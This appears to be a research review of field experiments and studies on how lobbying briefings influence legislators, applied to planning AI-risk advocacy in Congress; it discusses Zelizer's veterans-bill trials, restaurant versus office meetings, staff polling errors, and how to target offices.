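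Cue-taking would complicate the comparison between invited and uninvited offices, because a briefing could influence legislators the campaign never contacted. In the earlier hypothetical example, 18 of 100 invited offices cosponsored, against 10 of 100 uninvited ones. If three of those 10 signed only because an invited colleague asked them, the uninvited group would have produced seven cosponsors without the campaign. The true effect would then be 11 percentage points, and the comparison would underestimate it as 8.

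### Voters and party leaders

A legislator can believe every word of a briefing and still do nothing in public, because acting on it would lose votes at home or anger party leaders. These incentives could outweigh everything described so far. *Lobbying and Legislative Representation* (Serlin and You, 2025) models votes in Congress on the environment, healthcare and immigration. In votes simulated from that model, a district's opinion on the issue alone correctly predicted about 74 per cent of the choices. Some of that accuracy reflects party, since conservative districts tend to elect Republicans, but either way it leaves briefers less room to change a legislator's position.

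Legislators may have more room than usual to change their positions on AI. Republicans disagreed openly about the moratorium on state AI laws, and a party can't hold its members to a position it hasn't settled on. That room could shrink quickly if leaders in either party decide to fight the other over AI regulation.

Briefings can also work through these incentives. Legislators often misjudge what their voters want. Serlin and You cite Hansen's history of the farm lobby, in which groups got members of Congress to listen by telling them what their constituents thought. An office shown a poll of its own district might change its position without changing its view of AI. The next section covers randomised trials of such polls.

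### Visits to cancel the other side's visits

Austen-Smith and Wright proposed in 1994 that groups also lobby legislators who already agree with them, to cancel the influence of opponents. This is called counteractive lobbying. For example, if a company's lobbyists have just visited a member who favours mandatory audits, an AI-risk organisation might brief that member in response. If the briefing works, the member's position doesn't change, and a campaign that counts only new supporters will record a failure. The effect would be visible only by comparing the member with similar allies who were not briefed and whose support weakened.

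In Austen-Smith and Wright's model, both sides ignore legislators who are unlikely to move and concentrate on those who are close to undecided. Weak allies should therefore get no more visits than weak opponents, and fewer than undecided members. Hall and Deardorff doubt that the model explains much, because in practice lobbyists spend most of their time on their strongest allies. Serlin and You's data also fit the model poorly. A legislator faced lobbying from at least one side on 19 per cent of roll-call votes, but from both sides on only 2 per cent.

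That 2 per cent is probably too low, because Serlin and You could identify contacts only through lobbyists who make campaign donations. AI regulation also has obvious opponents. Large technology companies wanted the moratorium on state laws, and Nvidia fought restrictions on its sales. Legislators who are won over can later withdraw their support. A later section covers opposing lobbyists and the reversals of Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte.

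### Whom lobbyists actually meet

American lobbying disclosures do not name the offices visited, except in reports on foreign clients, so some of the best records of meetings come from Chile. A 2014 law requires Chilean officials to report their meetings with outside interests. Alemán and Dockendorff collected records of 5,129 meetings that members of the lower house held with businesses, unions and professional associations between 2014 and 2022, and estimated each legislator's ideology from their votes.

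Alemán and Dockendorff found that groups met their allies more often than their opponents. Their model predicts that over a four-year term, a typical left-wing legislator has about 2.5 meetings with big business and a typical right-wing one about 4.5. It predicts 6.7 meetings with unions for the left-wing legislator and 4.2 for the right-wing one. Moderates did not get more meetings than legislators with firm views, which is evidence against both vote-buying and counteractive lobbying. Moderate allies got fewer meetings than other allies, contrary to Awad's prediction.

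Influential legislators also had more meetings. Members of the finance committee had about 31 per cent more, and legislators who were well connected through jointly written bills had more as well. The second pattern would be expected if groups were relying on cue-taking, but well-connected legislators may simply be more active and easier to meet.

Opponents still got a fair number of visits, which pure subsidy theory cannot explain. Some of these meetings were plainly attempts to persuade. A representative of tobacco farmers met one deputy to talk him into voting against a bill, and a public employees' union tried to get Gabriel Boric, later Chile's president, to reject another. But only about a fifth of business meetings and 29 per cent of union meetings mentioned any bill or law, so for most meetings there is no obvious vote to check.

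The analysis of the Chilean records leaves out cause groups, which accounted for most of the remaining meetings, because they lack long-standing ties to the left or right. Most AI-risk organisations would be cause groups. The records also list only meetings that took place, so if opponents turn down more invitations, groups will appear to prefer their allies even if they invite everyone equally. The records don't show what effect the meetings had.

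### How far lobbying shifts votes

Serlin and You tried to measure the effect of lobbying on votes in Congress. They had no record of meetings, so they inferred them from two disclosures. Interest groups must name the lobbyists they hire on each issue, and lobbyists must report their donations to legislators. In 2013, for example, James Conrad lobbied Congress on environmental matters for ExxonMobil and donated to Senator Tim Kaine, so the data link ExxonMobil to Kaine on that issue.

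They then modelled each vote roughly as follows:

chance of a yes vote = general support for the bill + (legislator's ideology × bill's ideological direction) + β × (log of groups lobbying for − log of groups lobbying against)

The model includes an ideology term because lobbyists choose friendly legislators. Without it, β, which measures the effect of lobbying, would also reflect votes that those legislators were going to cast anyway.

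Serlin and You found the largest effect on healthcare, where 10 per cent more groups lobbying a legislator for a bill raised the chance of a yes vote by about 0.2 percentage points. By the same formula, doubling the number of groups would add about 1.3 points. The estimate for the environment was half as large, and the one for immigration was too imprecise to rule out zero. These effects are small but can decide close votes, since doubling the number of supporting groups lobbying every House member would add five or six votes out of 435.

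A lobbyist who only subsidised legislators' work would change no votes, so the results suggest that some persuasion happens, though most of the influence seems to come by other means. Legislators who were lobbied more on an issue introduced more bills on it and got a larger share of them passed. Those who were lobbied more on other issues introduced fewer bills on that issue, which is consistent with offices having a fixed amount of attention. They also scored lower on effectiveness on that issue, but this link largely disappeared when the researchers compared the same legislator over time. Serlin and You do not claim that lobbying caused any of this, since groups may seek out legislators who are already effective.

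The vote estimates may not carry over directly to AI briefings. Donations are a rough proxy for meetings, and random errors in who met whom would tend to make the effect look smaller than it is. The donation itself may have helped win the vote. Lobbyists may also pick legislators who already like a particular bill for reasons unrelated to ideology, which would inflate the estimate, or those who are wavering, which would shrink it. The data would miss a charity whose researchers never donate. Congress has also fought over healthcare and the environment for decades, and most members know where they stand. Legislators who have never had to vote on loss of control might be easier to persuade, though this study provides no evidence that they are.

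### What each account predicts

On established issues, the evidence favours subsidy and attention over persuasion as explanations. A campaign that briefs Congress on AI risk should therefore expect its clearest results from members who were already worried, who may ask more questions, make more statements and perhaps introduce a bill. If a member with no record of concern cosponsored a bill after a briefing, that would be better evidence of persuasion, provided no trusted colleague had signed on first. A single meeting can work in more than one of these ways.

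| Account | Who responds | Statements | Hearings | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Undecided members who find the visitor credible | New concerns or reasons | Questions about the evidence | Some undecided members switch |
| Legislative subsidy | Existing allies | More of them, in the same direction | More prepared questions from allies | Almost no change |
| Attention | Offices not yet working on AI | More mentions, for or against, then a decline | AI comes up more often | Few switches, but more bills reach a vote |
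| Cue-taking | Colleagues of a convert, briefed or not | Similar positions spread after the convert's | Interest clusters within committees | Colleagues move together |
| Electoral and party incentives | Members whose voters and leaders allow it | Close to the district's or party's line | Questions that suit the party | Party and district outweigh the briefing |
| Counteractive lobbying | Allies whom opponents also visit | Allies repeat their position | Allies rebut opponents' claims | Fewer defections |

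## Who should deliver the briefing, and where: the field experiments

A few political scientists have tested personal briefings by randomly choosing which legislators receive them. Most of these trials took place in state legislatures, and none concerned AI. The briefers included an intern, a disabled veteran and a lobbying firm, and they met legislators in offices and restaurants, so the results bear on both who should give a briefing and where.

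### A caucus intern with one-page reports

In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) describes experiments he ran as a doctoral student during two years in a southern state legislature. He interned there for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in veterans' affairs.

In the first year, Zelizer's experiment covered 76 of the 99 members of the lower house and 16 veterans bills, nearly all that members proposed that session. He randomly assigned each member four of the bills, then met the members one at a time and took them through a one-page report on each bill. One report concerned students in military officer training, who could lose a public scholarship because their extra courses used up their allowance. It explained the existing rule, the problem, the proposed change and the cost, more than $200,000 a year. Zelizer told members that the caucus had not endorsed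 any of the bills, and he did not discuss which politicians or groups supported them.

Members cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills they had been briefed on and 8.1 per cent of the others. After Zelizer adjusted for how popular each bill was and how often each member cosponsored bills, the difference was 5.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance, and an effect at least twice that size is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Nearly every member took the meeting, so this intention-to-treat effect is close to the effect of the briefing itself.

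The briefings had about the same effect on bills that reached the floor (5.8 points) as on bills that did not (5.2). Zelizer reasoned that if briefings worked only by making members aware that a bill existed, they should have had no effect on bills that reached the floor, since every member eventually hears of those. The result counts against awareness as the only explanation, at least for bills that members would have heard about anyway.

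One bill contained a drafting error so serious that powerful lobbyists opposed it, and Zelizer's briefings on it were critical. The sponsor corrected the error before the vote, but members who had heard the criticism were still about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill than other members, 93 per cent of whom supported it. They were also about 16 points less likely to cosponsor it. These estimates come from a single bill that Zelizer picked out afterwards, and he warns against reading much into them. If they are right, honest briefings can reduce support for a bill even after the flaw they describe has been fixed.

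The members who responded were mostly those already inclined to agree with the bill's sponsor, which Zelizer measured by how often they had signed the sponsor's other bills. Briefings hardly affected members who rarely signed those bills. At the average level of agreement, briefed members cosponsored 10.7 per cent of the time and unbriefed members 5.1 per cent, and the gap widened as agreement rose. This fits both the subsidy account and the theory that advice works best between people with similar goals. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than for the main result. The pattern is statistically clear only when Zelizer measures agreement in the same session as the briefings, and the briefings might have affected that agreement. With the previous session's records, which exclude first-term members, the estimate falls by about half and is smaller than its standard error.

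The legislature was also unusually short of information about veterans. None of its 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans' groups, and it had abolished its committee on veterans' affairs a few years earlier. In the following term, the share of veterans bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5 per cent to 4.7 per cent. Other changes may have contributed to that fall, but a one-page report was probably more useful there than it would be in most legislatures.

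### Colleagues who shared an office

The following year Zelizer repeated the trial with 81 members and 16 new bills, partly to study whether members take cues from one another. Most members of the house shared an office suite with one or two colleagues, often friends from neighbouring districts. If unbriefed members were more likely to cosponsor a bill when an officemate had been briefed on it, the officemate had presumably passed on something from the briefing. The table combines both years and leaves out members who had no officemates.

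| Who received the staffer's briefing on the bill | Member–bill pairs | Cosponsored | Adjusted effect, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,127 | 10.4% | – |
| Only an officemate | 372 | 19.1% | 3.5 (1.6) |
| Only the member | 257 | 20.8% | 4.5 (1.9) |
| Both | 88 | 19.7% | 11.8 (2.9) |

A second-hand briefing had almost four-fifths the effect of a direct one. Both estimates are uncertain, so the ratio is too, but the cue effect is unlikely to be pure chance. This suggests that a campaign that counts only the members it briefs may miss a good part of its effect.

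Zelizer also concludes that briefings and cues strengthen each other, since their combined effect (11.8) is larger than the sum of their separate effects (3.5 and 4.5). In the raw percentages, though, members who had both a briefing and a cue signed slightly less often than members who had only a briefing. This is because Zelizer never briefed two officemates on the same bill in the second year, so all 88 pairs in the bottom row come from the first year, when members signed fewer bills in general. The 19.7 per cent rate is well above that lower starting point, but it amounts to only about 17 signatures. In Zelizer's simulations, chance alone produced a combined effect this large about one time in twenty, so the finding is too uncertain for an advocate to plan a campaign around.

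The cue effect was 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor and 0.3 points for bills that died in committee. Legislators seem to ask a colleague what to do only when a vote is coming. Zelizer could not randomise which bills reached the floor, so this comparison is less reliable than the main one, but it is discouraging for briefings on frontier AI, on which Congress hardly ever votes.

Members of Congress don't share office suites. Zelizer notes that Rogowski and Sinclair used the lottery for congressional office space to test whether members influence their neighbours, and found no consequential effect. But sharing a suite with a friend is a much closer connection than having offices next to each other. The congressional equivalent of an officemate might be a state colleague or the senior member on a subcommittee, though Zelizer's data can't confirm this. He tested other connections,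 such as neighbouring districts and similar ideology, but the estimates were too imprecise to use.

In a third experiment, the Bipartisan Freshman Caucus discussed randomly selected bills at its meetings. Discussion increased both cosponsorship and votes for those bills, especially among legislators from the party opposite the sponsor's. Legislators were normally less willing to support a bill from the other party, even when its sponsor was ideologically close to them, but discussion nearly eliminated this difference. Because whole bills were randomized, Zelizer had far fewer independent comparisons than in the briefing trials, so the result is less certain. It is still the best experimental argument for discussing AI risk with a bipartisan group of legislators, such as the new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, as well as with individual offices.

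### An outside advocate with the same information

The second year of Zelizer's work included another arm, in which an outsider delivered the same information. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) report this arm and three other field experiments in *The Limits of Lobbying*. They conclude that lobbyists' expertise had no detectable influence on legislators' public positions, but only this one of the four experiments involved face-to-face meetings.

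The outsider was a disabled veteran who had once interned for a state senator. He attended the Veterans Caucus, raised money for veterans and interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. He was therefore better connected than most citizens, but he was not a paid professional. He met 22 of his 24 randomly assigned legislators in their offices and covered every bill he was supposed to. The caucus staffer met 25 of his 29.

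| Who briefed the member on the bill | Member–bill pairs | Cosponsored | Adjusted effect, in points (standard error) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,084 | 16.3% | – | – |
| Advocate | 96 | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) | −5.3 to 2.9 |
| Staffer | 116 | 26.7% | 4.0 (3.1) | −2.1 to 10.1 |

The last column, calculated from the standard errors, gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The staffer's raw advantage over no briefing, 10.4 points, shrinks to 4.0 after adjustment because two bills that were popular with everyone happened to be disproportionately assigned to him. With a standard error of 3.1, the adjusted advantage could easily be luck. If his briefings had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in five.

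Camp and colleagues nevertheless write that the information was influential when the staffer provided it, and suggest that nonpartisan staff may be more credible than outside advocates. This trial alone does not establish that the staffer was more persuasive, because the difference between the two briefers was 5.2 points, with a standard error of about 3.7. The advocate's result is more informative than the staffer's. Its confidence interval excludes an effect as large as the 5.0 points measured for the staffer the year before, so the advocate very probably had less effect than the staffer did that year.

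The case for the staffer is stronger if both years count. Averaging his two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an effect of about 4.8 points with a standard error of 1.5, which is good evidence that his briefings worked. That effect is also about 6 points higher than the advocate's, and with a standard error of about 2.6, the difference is unlikely to be chance. But the advocate took part only in the second year, when the bills were different and members were cosponsoring much more, so the lottery no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

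A larger problem is that the trial had only one staffer and one advocate. The lottery made the legislators in each group comparable, but one of the two men may have been clearer, better prepared or more likeable. Camp and colleagues write that the same staffer had given the previous year's briefings, which would make him Zelizer, a co-author of the paper who knew the experiment's purpose and had a year's practice. This is no sign of misconduct, and legislative leaders had approved the project. But the staffer's better results could reflect differences between this researcher and this veteran just as well as a general advantage of staff over outsiders. A trial would need several briefers of each kind to distinguish between these explanations.

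The advocate may have failed because legislators assumed that he supported every veterans bill. The staffer had no declared position and had criticised at least one bill. Outsiders can evidently move legislators in other ways. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023) describes a Michigan trial in which phone calls from constituents raised support for an anti-bullying bill by about 12 points. But those calls gave legislators information about voters rather than policy analysis like the veteran's.

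The other three trials by Camp and colleagues took place in a more professional legislature in the Northeast and used written material. A college's lobbyist, and later the president of a trade association, sent around 200 legislators information on higher-education funding and asked them to post support on Twitter. Hardly any did, with or without the information, and in the last trial nobody in either group did. These results are weak evidence about meetings. Several offices replied with form letters that thanked the lobbyist for his views and praised education without taking a position on the programme, which is another example of politeness that a campaign could mistake for success.

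### Restaurants and offices in California

In a California experiment, the briefers were professional lobbyists and the setting varied. For *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) had a lobbying firm randomly divide the state's legislators into three equal groups. The firm asked to meet one group in their Capitol offices and another in a local restaurant, and did not contact the third. The meetings were sometimes with an aide, and in both settings the lobbyist asked for a social media post supporting the same state policy.

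Meeting legislators in a restaurant increased their support, but meeting them in an office apparently did not. *When lobbyists and legislators socialize, lobbyists are more likely to get what they want*, the researchers' own summary for the politics website Good Authority, reports that support was more than 25 points higher in the restaurant group than in either of the other groups. As in Zelizer's first trial, the legislators who moved most were those already close to the lobbyists' position.

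Camp and colleagues cite the same experiment but put the effect at 12 points. Neither account mentions the other figure. Most likely, 12 is an average over everyone the firm lobbied. If the restaurant meetings added 25 points and the office meetings nothing, the average over two equal groups would be 12.5, and Camp and colleagues present their figure as the effect of lobbying in general. The other possibility is that 12 is the intention-to-treat effect of an invitation to a restaurant and 25 is the effect of actually going. That would require that only about half of those invited went, but the authors say that a high proportion accepted. On either reading, 25 points is the most that a restaurant meeting achieved, so it is not a sound forecast for meetings in general.

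The estimate is also imprecise. California has 120 legislators, so each group had about 40, and a difference of 25 points means about ten people. With groups that small, the margin of error is between 13 and 21 points either way, depending on how many legislators would have posted without any lobbying. The experiment involved only one firm and one policy, and legislators were asked for a social media post, which is a smaller commitment than cosponsoring a bill.

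Grose and colleagues think the restaurant worked because people are more relaxed and less interrupted there, and because giving up time outside the office signals that the request matters. The restaurant meetings may also have been longer. The experiment can't separate these explanations, which imply different tactics. If only length matters, an hour-long meeting in the office would be enough.

Groups can't copy the tactic directly in Washington, because House and Senate rules bar members and aides from accepting a meal from a registered lobbyist, or from an organisation that employs one, with narrow exceptions such as large events. Meeting for coffee is allowed if each person pays, but that is a different treatment and has not been tested. The office result is more relevant to most AI-risk groups, which mostly hold their meetings in offices. When a professional lobbyist visited legislators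 in their offices and made a modest request, those legislators gave about as much support as legislators who were not contacted.

### Researchers matched with congressional offices

Only one of these trials took place in Congress. *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a Pennsylvania State University programme that connects academics with legislators' offices. The trial covered 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers in 2019 and focused on child and family policy.

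First, a trained member of the programme's staff emails each office to request a meeting, where they discuss the office's goals and the questions it needs answered. Meanwhile, the programme trains researchers in how Congress works and what counts as lobbying, and groups them by expertise. It then matches a team of researchers to each office's goals and questions and sets up a meeting. The office can ask for more help, such as a fact sheet, a witness for a hearing or comments on draft text. Neither the staff nor the researchers lobby for a bill. The comparison offices received only research material that was already public.

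Ten congressional offices made 79 requests for evidence in an earlier pilot, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, a later overview of the programme. This suggests that offices want this kind of help. Legislative assistants, who usually take meetings on AI, were the largest group of aides Crowley and colleagues surveyed in the full trial.

Crowley and colleagues' main result concerns the wording of bills. They looked for references to research, such as a cited finding, a mention of a randomised trial or a call for a new study, in the bills on children and families that each office introduced. They report that "23.30% more" of the offices in the programme introduced a bill with such a reference, and that about 21 per cent fewer introduced one without it. Offices in the two groups were about equally likely to introduce a bill on children and families at all.

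The 23.30 figure could mean percentage points or a relative increase, and the difference matters a good deal. The percentages in the paper imply that the analysis covered 92 offices, 60 of which introduced a bill with research language. Suppose the groups were the same size. A gap of 23 percentage points would then mean about 35 of 46 offices compared with 25 of 46, which would rarely happen by chance. A relative increase of 23 per cent would mean about 33 compared with 27, and chance would produce such a gap about one time in six. The authors treat the result as real, so they probably mean percentage points.

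The aides' survey answers changed less. Those in the programme rated research 7 per cent higher as a way of understanding issues, but no higher for designing a policy or for defending or attacking an existing proposal. The 7 per cent difference has a p-value of 0.04, so it would not be significant after correcting for the three comparisons. Aides may also have rated research higher out of gratitude to the researchers who had just helped them.

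Crowley and colleagues did not examine votes, speeches, posts or cosponsorship, so their trial is a poor guide for a campaign that wants legislators to change position. They measured research language in bills, which doesn't show which side a bill is on. A bill to ban superintelligence and a bill to speed up its development could both cite studies. A bill that merely ordered a study of frontier AI would also count as a success, although legislators sometimes order studies to avoid deciding. If the percentage-point reading is right, the trial does show that outsiders can affect the text of federal bills within six months by helping offices with work they already planned. This is very close to what Hall and Deardorff meant by a legislative subsidy.

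In the trial, the programme also helped researchers keep up their contact with policymakers, which declined over the months among those without its support. Scientists recruited by an AI-risk group to brief Congress will probably do less of it over time if the group trains them only once.

Crowley and Scott (2023) later reported similar results for substance abuse, human trafficking and state legislation in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*. They designed the programme, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023), another trial by members of the same team, did measure public statements, but it tested written fact sheets sent to state legislators.

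### What carries over to AI risk

Zelizer was an academic from outside the legislature who became an insider when a caucus that members trusted gave him a desk and a title. Congress has similar arrangements, including fellowships, specialist posts on committees and the Congressional Research Service, which briefs any office that asks. If the staff advantage is real, an AI-risk funder might get more from supporting a technically trained fellow than from another round of visits. The funder would have to accept that the fellow works for the office and would be expected to report any flaw in the funder's favourite bill. Zelizer's experience with the badly drafted bill suggests that such a report would lose the bill votes. Advocates who tried to control what a fellow said would also risk the neutrality that makes the arrangement useful.

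Briefings had several advantages in the veterans trials that they lack on AI. The southern legislature had few staff and no lobbyists on the subject, and Zelizer usually spoke to the legislator in person. A visitor to Congress usually speaks to an aide, who may forget the message or fail to persuade others in the office. The aide also has other sources of information, and by late 2026 frontier AI has plenty of lobbyists and news coverage. *Informational Lobbying*, a review of the research by a writer on an online forum, concludes that lobbying probably works better on issues the public isn't watching, though it rates the evidence in this field well below that in other social sciences. A briefing on AI is now probably most useful for details the news doesn't cover, such as how a particular bill defines superintelligence.

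The experiments give little evidence that members are easy to persuade about loss of control just because many still have no settled view of it. In both Zelizer's first trial and the California one, the people who were persuaded were already near the position. They are harder to identify on a new issue, since few members have voted on it. Zelizer's measure doesn't need those votes, because it uses how often a member signs the lead sponsor's other bills, whatever their subject. By that measure, most Republicans would be poor prospects for Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, even if they were frightened of superintelligence. The choice of sponsor may therefore matter as much as the choice of briefer.

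AI-risk groups also ask legislators to support bills that would do much more than those in Zelizer's study. Only one of his 16 first-year bills received a single vote against it, and a typical objection was that a bill would cost the state a few hundred thousand dollars. The FRONTIER Act would let a cabinet secretary suspend the use of a commercial AI model. Legislators cosponsor a bill when it appeals to them enough, and a briefing that adds a little appeal will win over few who start far from that point. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a senator's mind about a prominent issue like the Affordable Care Act.

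How much this matters depends on whether briefings add a fixed number of percentage points or increase existing support proportionally. Suppose an AI bill has 10 cosponsors among the 435 voting members of the House, and every office receives a briefing as good as Zelizer's. If briefings add 5 percentage points, the bill gains about 22 cosponsors. If they increase the existing number by 60 per cent, which fits his first trial equally well, it gains six. The second figure is more plausible for a bill that few members are close to supporting, and even that could be too high.

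An effect that small is very hard to detect by comparing offices, but Zelizer's method partly solves this problem. He randomised which bills each member heard about, so 76 legislators gave him 1,216 comparisons. A campaign that cares about several AI bills could do the same by randomly choosing which of them to explain at each meeting, then checking whether offices sign those bills more often than the others. The method only works if a briefing on one bill doesn't change the office's view of the others. Zelizer saw no sign of such spillover between veterans bills, but an aide who hears a frightening account of loss of control in a briefing on incident reporting may well become more supportive of mandatory shutdown powers too. A campaign using this design would have to discuss only the selected bill at each meeting and omit the general case for worrying about AI, which many of the people who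 give these briefings would be reluctant to do.

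## Which offices to brief and what to bring to the meeting

Each office decides who comes to the meeting. Campaigns usually ask to meet the legislator but get an aide, whose seniority depends partly on who is asking.

### The legislator or an aide

For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed the offices of 191 representatives, all from one party, who had not cosponsored its bill. Each email asked for a half-hour meeting between about a dozen local CREDO members and the representative or, if that wasn't possible, an aide. All of these members had given money to political campaigns. The emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices described them as "local campaign donors", and the other emails called them constituents.

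| Most senior person the visitors met | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
|---|---|---|
| Representative or chief of staff | 3 (2.4%) | 8 (12.5%) |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 7 (5.5%) | 12 (18.8%) |
| Anyone at all | 72 (56.7%) | 33 (51.6%) |

Each row includes the people in the rows above it. The donors got no more meetings than the constituents, but they met more senior people. Gaps as large as those in the first two rows would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. These were mostly small donors, according to Kalla and Broockman's *Evidence that Legislators Grant Special Access to Donors*, and the emails did not claim that they had given to the representative being contacted.

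An AI-risk charity can't do much with this result, because mentioning its supporters' donations in a meeting request would look like offering money for a hearing. The results for constituents are more useful. Two emails, with no phone calls, got a meeting at more than half of the offices, but in nine out of ten of those meetings the most senior person ranked below legislative director. CREDO had asked to meet in the district, so some of these people were probably district staff, who rarely handle policy. A briefer who writes to the technology aide in Washington should reach someone more relevant, though no more senior.

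The trial can't show whether it is worth insisting on a meeting with the legislator rather than an aide. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and several of their offices had never answered the emails. The other experiments don't settle the question either. Zelizer briefed legislators in person and raised cosponsorship, while the Pennsylvania State University programme worked largely through aides and changed the text of bills, but none of the trials randomly assigned offices to a meeting with either the legislator or an aide.

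British campaigners meet legislators more easily than American ones do, so their experience doesn't transfer directly to Congress. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes García Martínez's work between late 2024 and May 2025 as a policy adviser at ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Nearly all of her meetings included a parliamentarian, and only eight were with staff alone. A British MP has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, whereas a House member can employ 18 full-time and so has more people to send in their place.

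García Martínez uses staff meetings to test new arguments, because aides ask more questions and admit what they don't understand. Orpheus warned that aides are too polite to be believed. Both may be right, because aides have little reason to hide that they don't know what "jailbreaking" means, but good reason to hide that the whole pitch didn't persuade them. A campaign can therefore trust aides' feedback on whether an explanation is clear, but not on whether it is persuasive.

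### What aides get wrong about voters

An aide who likes a proposal still has to tell the office how voters would react to it, and aides are often wrong about voters. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) describes a study in which chiefs of staff and legislative directors guessed what percentage of their constituents supported each of five policies. The researchers compared the guesses with estimates of opinion in each district or state. Most of these estimates were based on a national survey of around 50,000 people.

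The guesses were poor. Some 91 per cent of the aides underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 per cent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, while nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Working for a member in a close race generally didn't make guesses more accurate. Aides did worse if their own opinions differed from their constituents', or if they had more contact with business and conservative groups.

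Only 101 aides took part, 9.6 per cent of those invited, and Democratic offices were over-represented. The estimates of district opinion also have a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points, but on climate, 72 per cent of the aides' guesses were off by more than seven points.

More than 80 per cent of the same aides said that constituents' opinions or messages were very or extremely important to their advice. A briefer who brings a good district poll is therefore correcting a mistake on a subject the aide cares about. House offices can't regularly run their own representative polls. AI was not among the five issues, but aides' guesses about it are unlikely to be more accurate, because they had heard plenty from voters about those five and Congress had considered bills on all of them within about a year.

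The poll has to be credible, and an office can discount a campaign's own poll just as it can discount a campaigner's warning. García Martínez took British parliamentarians a YouGov poll, commissioned with ControlAI, in which 87 per cent of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. She found that parliamentarians generally received it well. A sceptical aide could reply that almost anybody will favour safety when the question mentions no trade-offs, and that the result doesn't show how many people would vote on the issue. A district poll that included questions about trade-offs and other priorities would be harder to dismiss. It might also show that voters don't care much, so the campaign should check the results before promising them to an office.

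In a survey experiment, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that aides were more likely to see a letter as representative of constituents' views if it came from a business than if it came from ordinary constituents. This may help companies that oppose AI regulation. An AI-risk group could also bring a local bank or hospital that fears AI-enabled cyberattacks, but nobody has tested whether this works on AI policy.

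### Allies, undecided members and opponents

The field experiments suggest that briefings mostly move legislators who are already inclined to agree. In the following example, which uses invented numbers that fit this pattern, a campaign can send 50 invitations to friendly members who have not signed its bill, to undecided members, or to opponents.

| Who gets the 50 invitations | Meetings held | Would have signed anyway | Sign after the meeting | New signatures due to the briefing |
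|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly members | 40 | 12 (30%) | 18 (45%) | 6 |
| Undecided members | 30 | 3 (10%) | 6 (20%) | 3 |
| Opponents | 20 | 0 | 1 (5%) | 1 |

The campaign gains six signatures if it invites only friendly members, and about three if it divides the invitations equally among the three groups. The friendly members' support rate is also an impressive 45 per cent, but two-thirds of those who signed would have done so without a meeting.

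The result depends heavily on how many friendly members would sign without a meeting. If 90 per cent would, 40 meetings could add at most four signatures. This is likely for a newly introduced bill, because the sponsor's friends sign when the sponsor asks. A campaign might do better to wait a few weeks and then brief the friendly members who still haven't signed. CREDO did something similar when it left existing cosponsors out of its meeting requests.

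A signature from an undecided member may also be worth more than one from an ally, especially if the member belongs to the other party and colleagues follow their lead. In the example, each undecided member who signed because of the briefing would have to bring in one more colleague to match the six signatures from friendly members. That is a lot to expect, even though Zelizer found that, among officemates, second-hand briefings worked nearly as well as direct ones. On these numbers, undecided members deserve some of the invitations and firm opponents very few. The best reason to meet an opponent may be to hear their objections before the other side's lobbyists raise them with other members.

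A committee seat barely affects this calculation if the campaign wants cosponsors, because any member of the chamber can sign, but it matters a great deal if the campaign wants members to ask questions at hearings. Suppose a committee has 30 members and a 40 per cent chance of holding a hearing on frontier AI, and each member has a 10 per cent chance of asking about loss of control if it does, so that a hearing produces three such questions on average. If the campaign briefs ten ordinary members and raises each one's chance of asking to 30 per cent, the expected gain is 10 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.8 questions. If it briefs only the chair and this raises the chance of a hearing from 40 to 60 per cent, the expected gain is 0.2 × 3, or 0.6 questions, from one meeting.

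Chairs are harder to meet, and one meeting may well not change a hearing schedule much. But in December 2026 the people worth meeting are the senior Democrats likely to take over committees in January, who are now deciding their agendas.

### Facts and stories

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment on what to send legislators about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of state legislators. They wrote six versions of the email. Two told a story, two gave expert information with a fact sheet, and two served as controls that only described the think tank. In each pair, one version focused on technological competition and the other on ethics. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match.

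Schiff and Schiff (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024) counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the material or on the registration link for a webinar for legislators, or attended the webinar. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, but the difference between the two was too small to show that either worked better. The ethical frame did as well as the competition frame with both parties.

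These are relative increases. If 10 per cent of offices engaged with the control email, the other two figures would be 12.8 and 13.4 per cent. If only 2 per cent did, they would be about 2.6 and 2.7 per cent. The control email offered only a link to the think tank's website, so part of the gap may be because a fact sheet or a news story is more tempting to click on.

Schiff and Schiff describe stories as "just as persuasive" as expert information, but a click shows curiosity rather than persuasion, and a legislator may click on an article to disagree with it. The experiment is good evidence about how to get an aide to open an attachment and perhaps accept a meeting, but not about how to win a cosponsor. It also took place a year before ChatGPT came out, when a state legislator could easily have had no opinion on AI.

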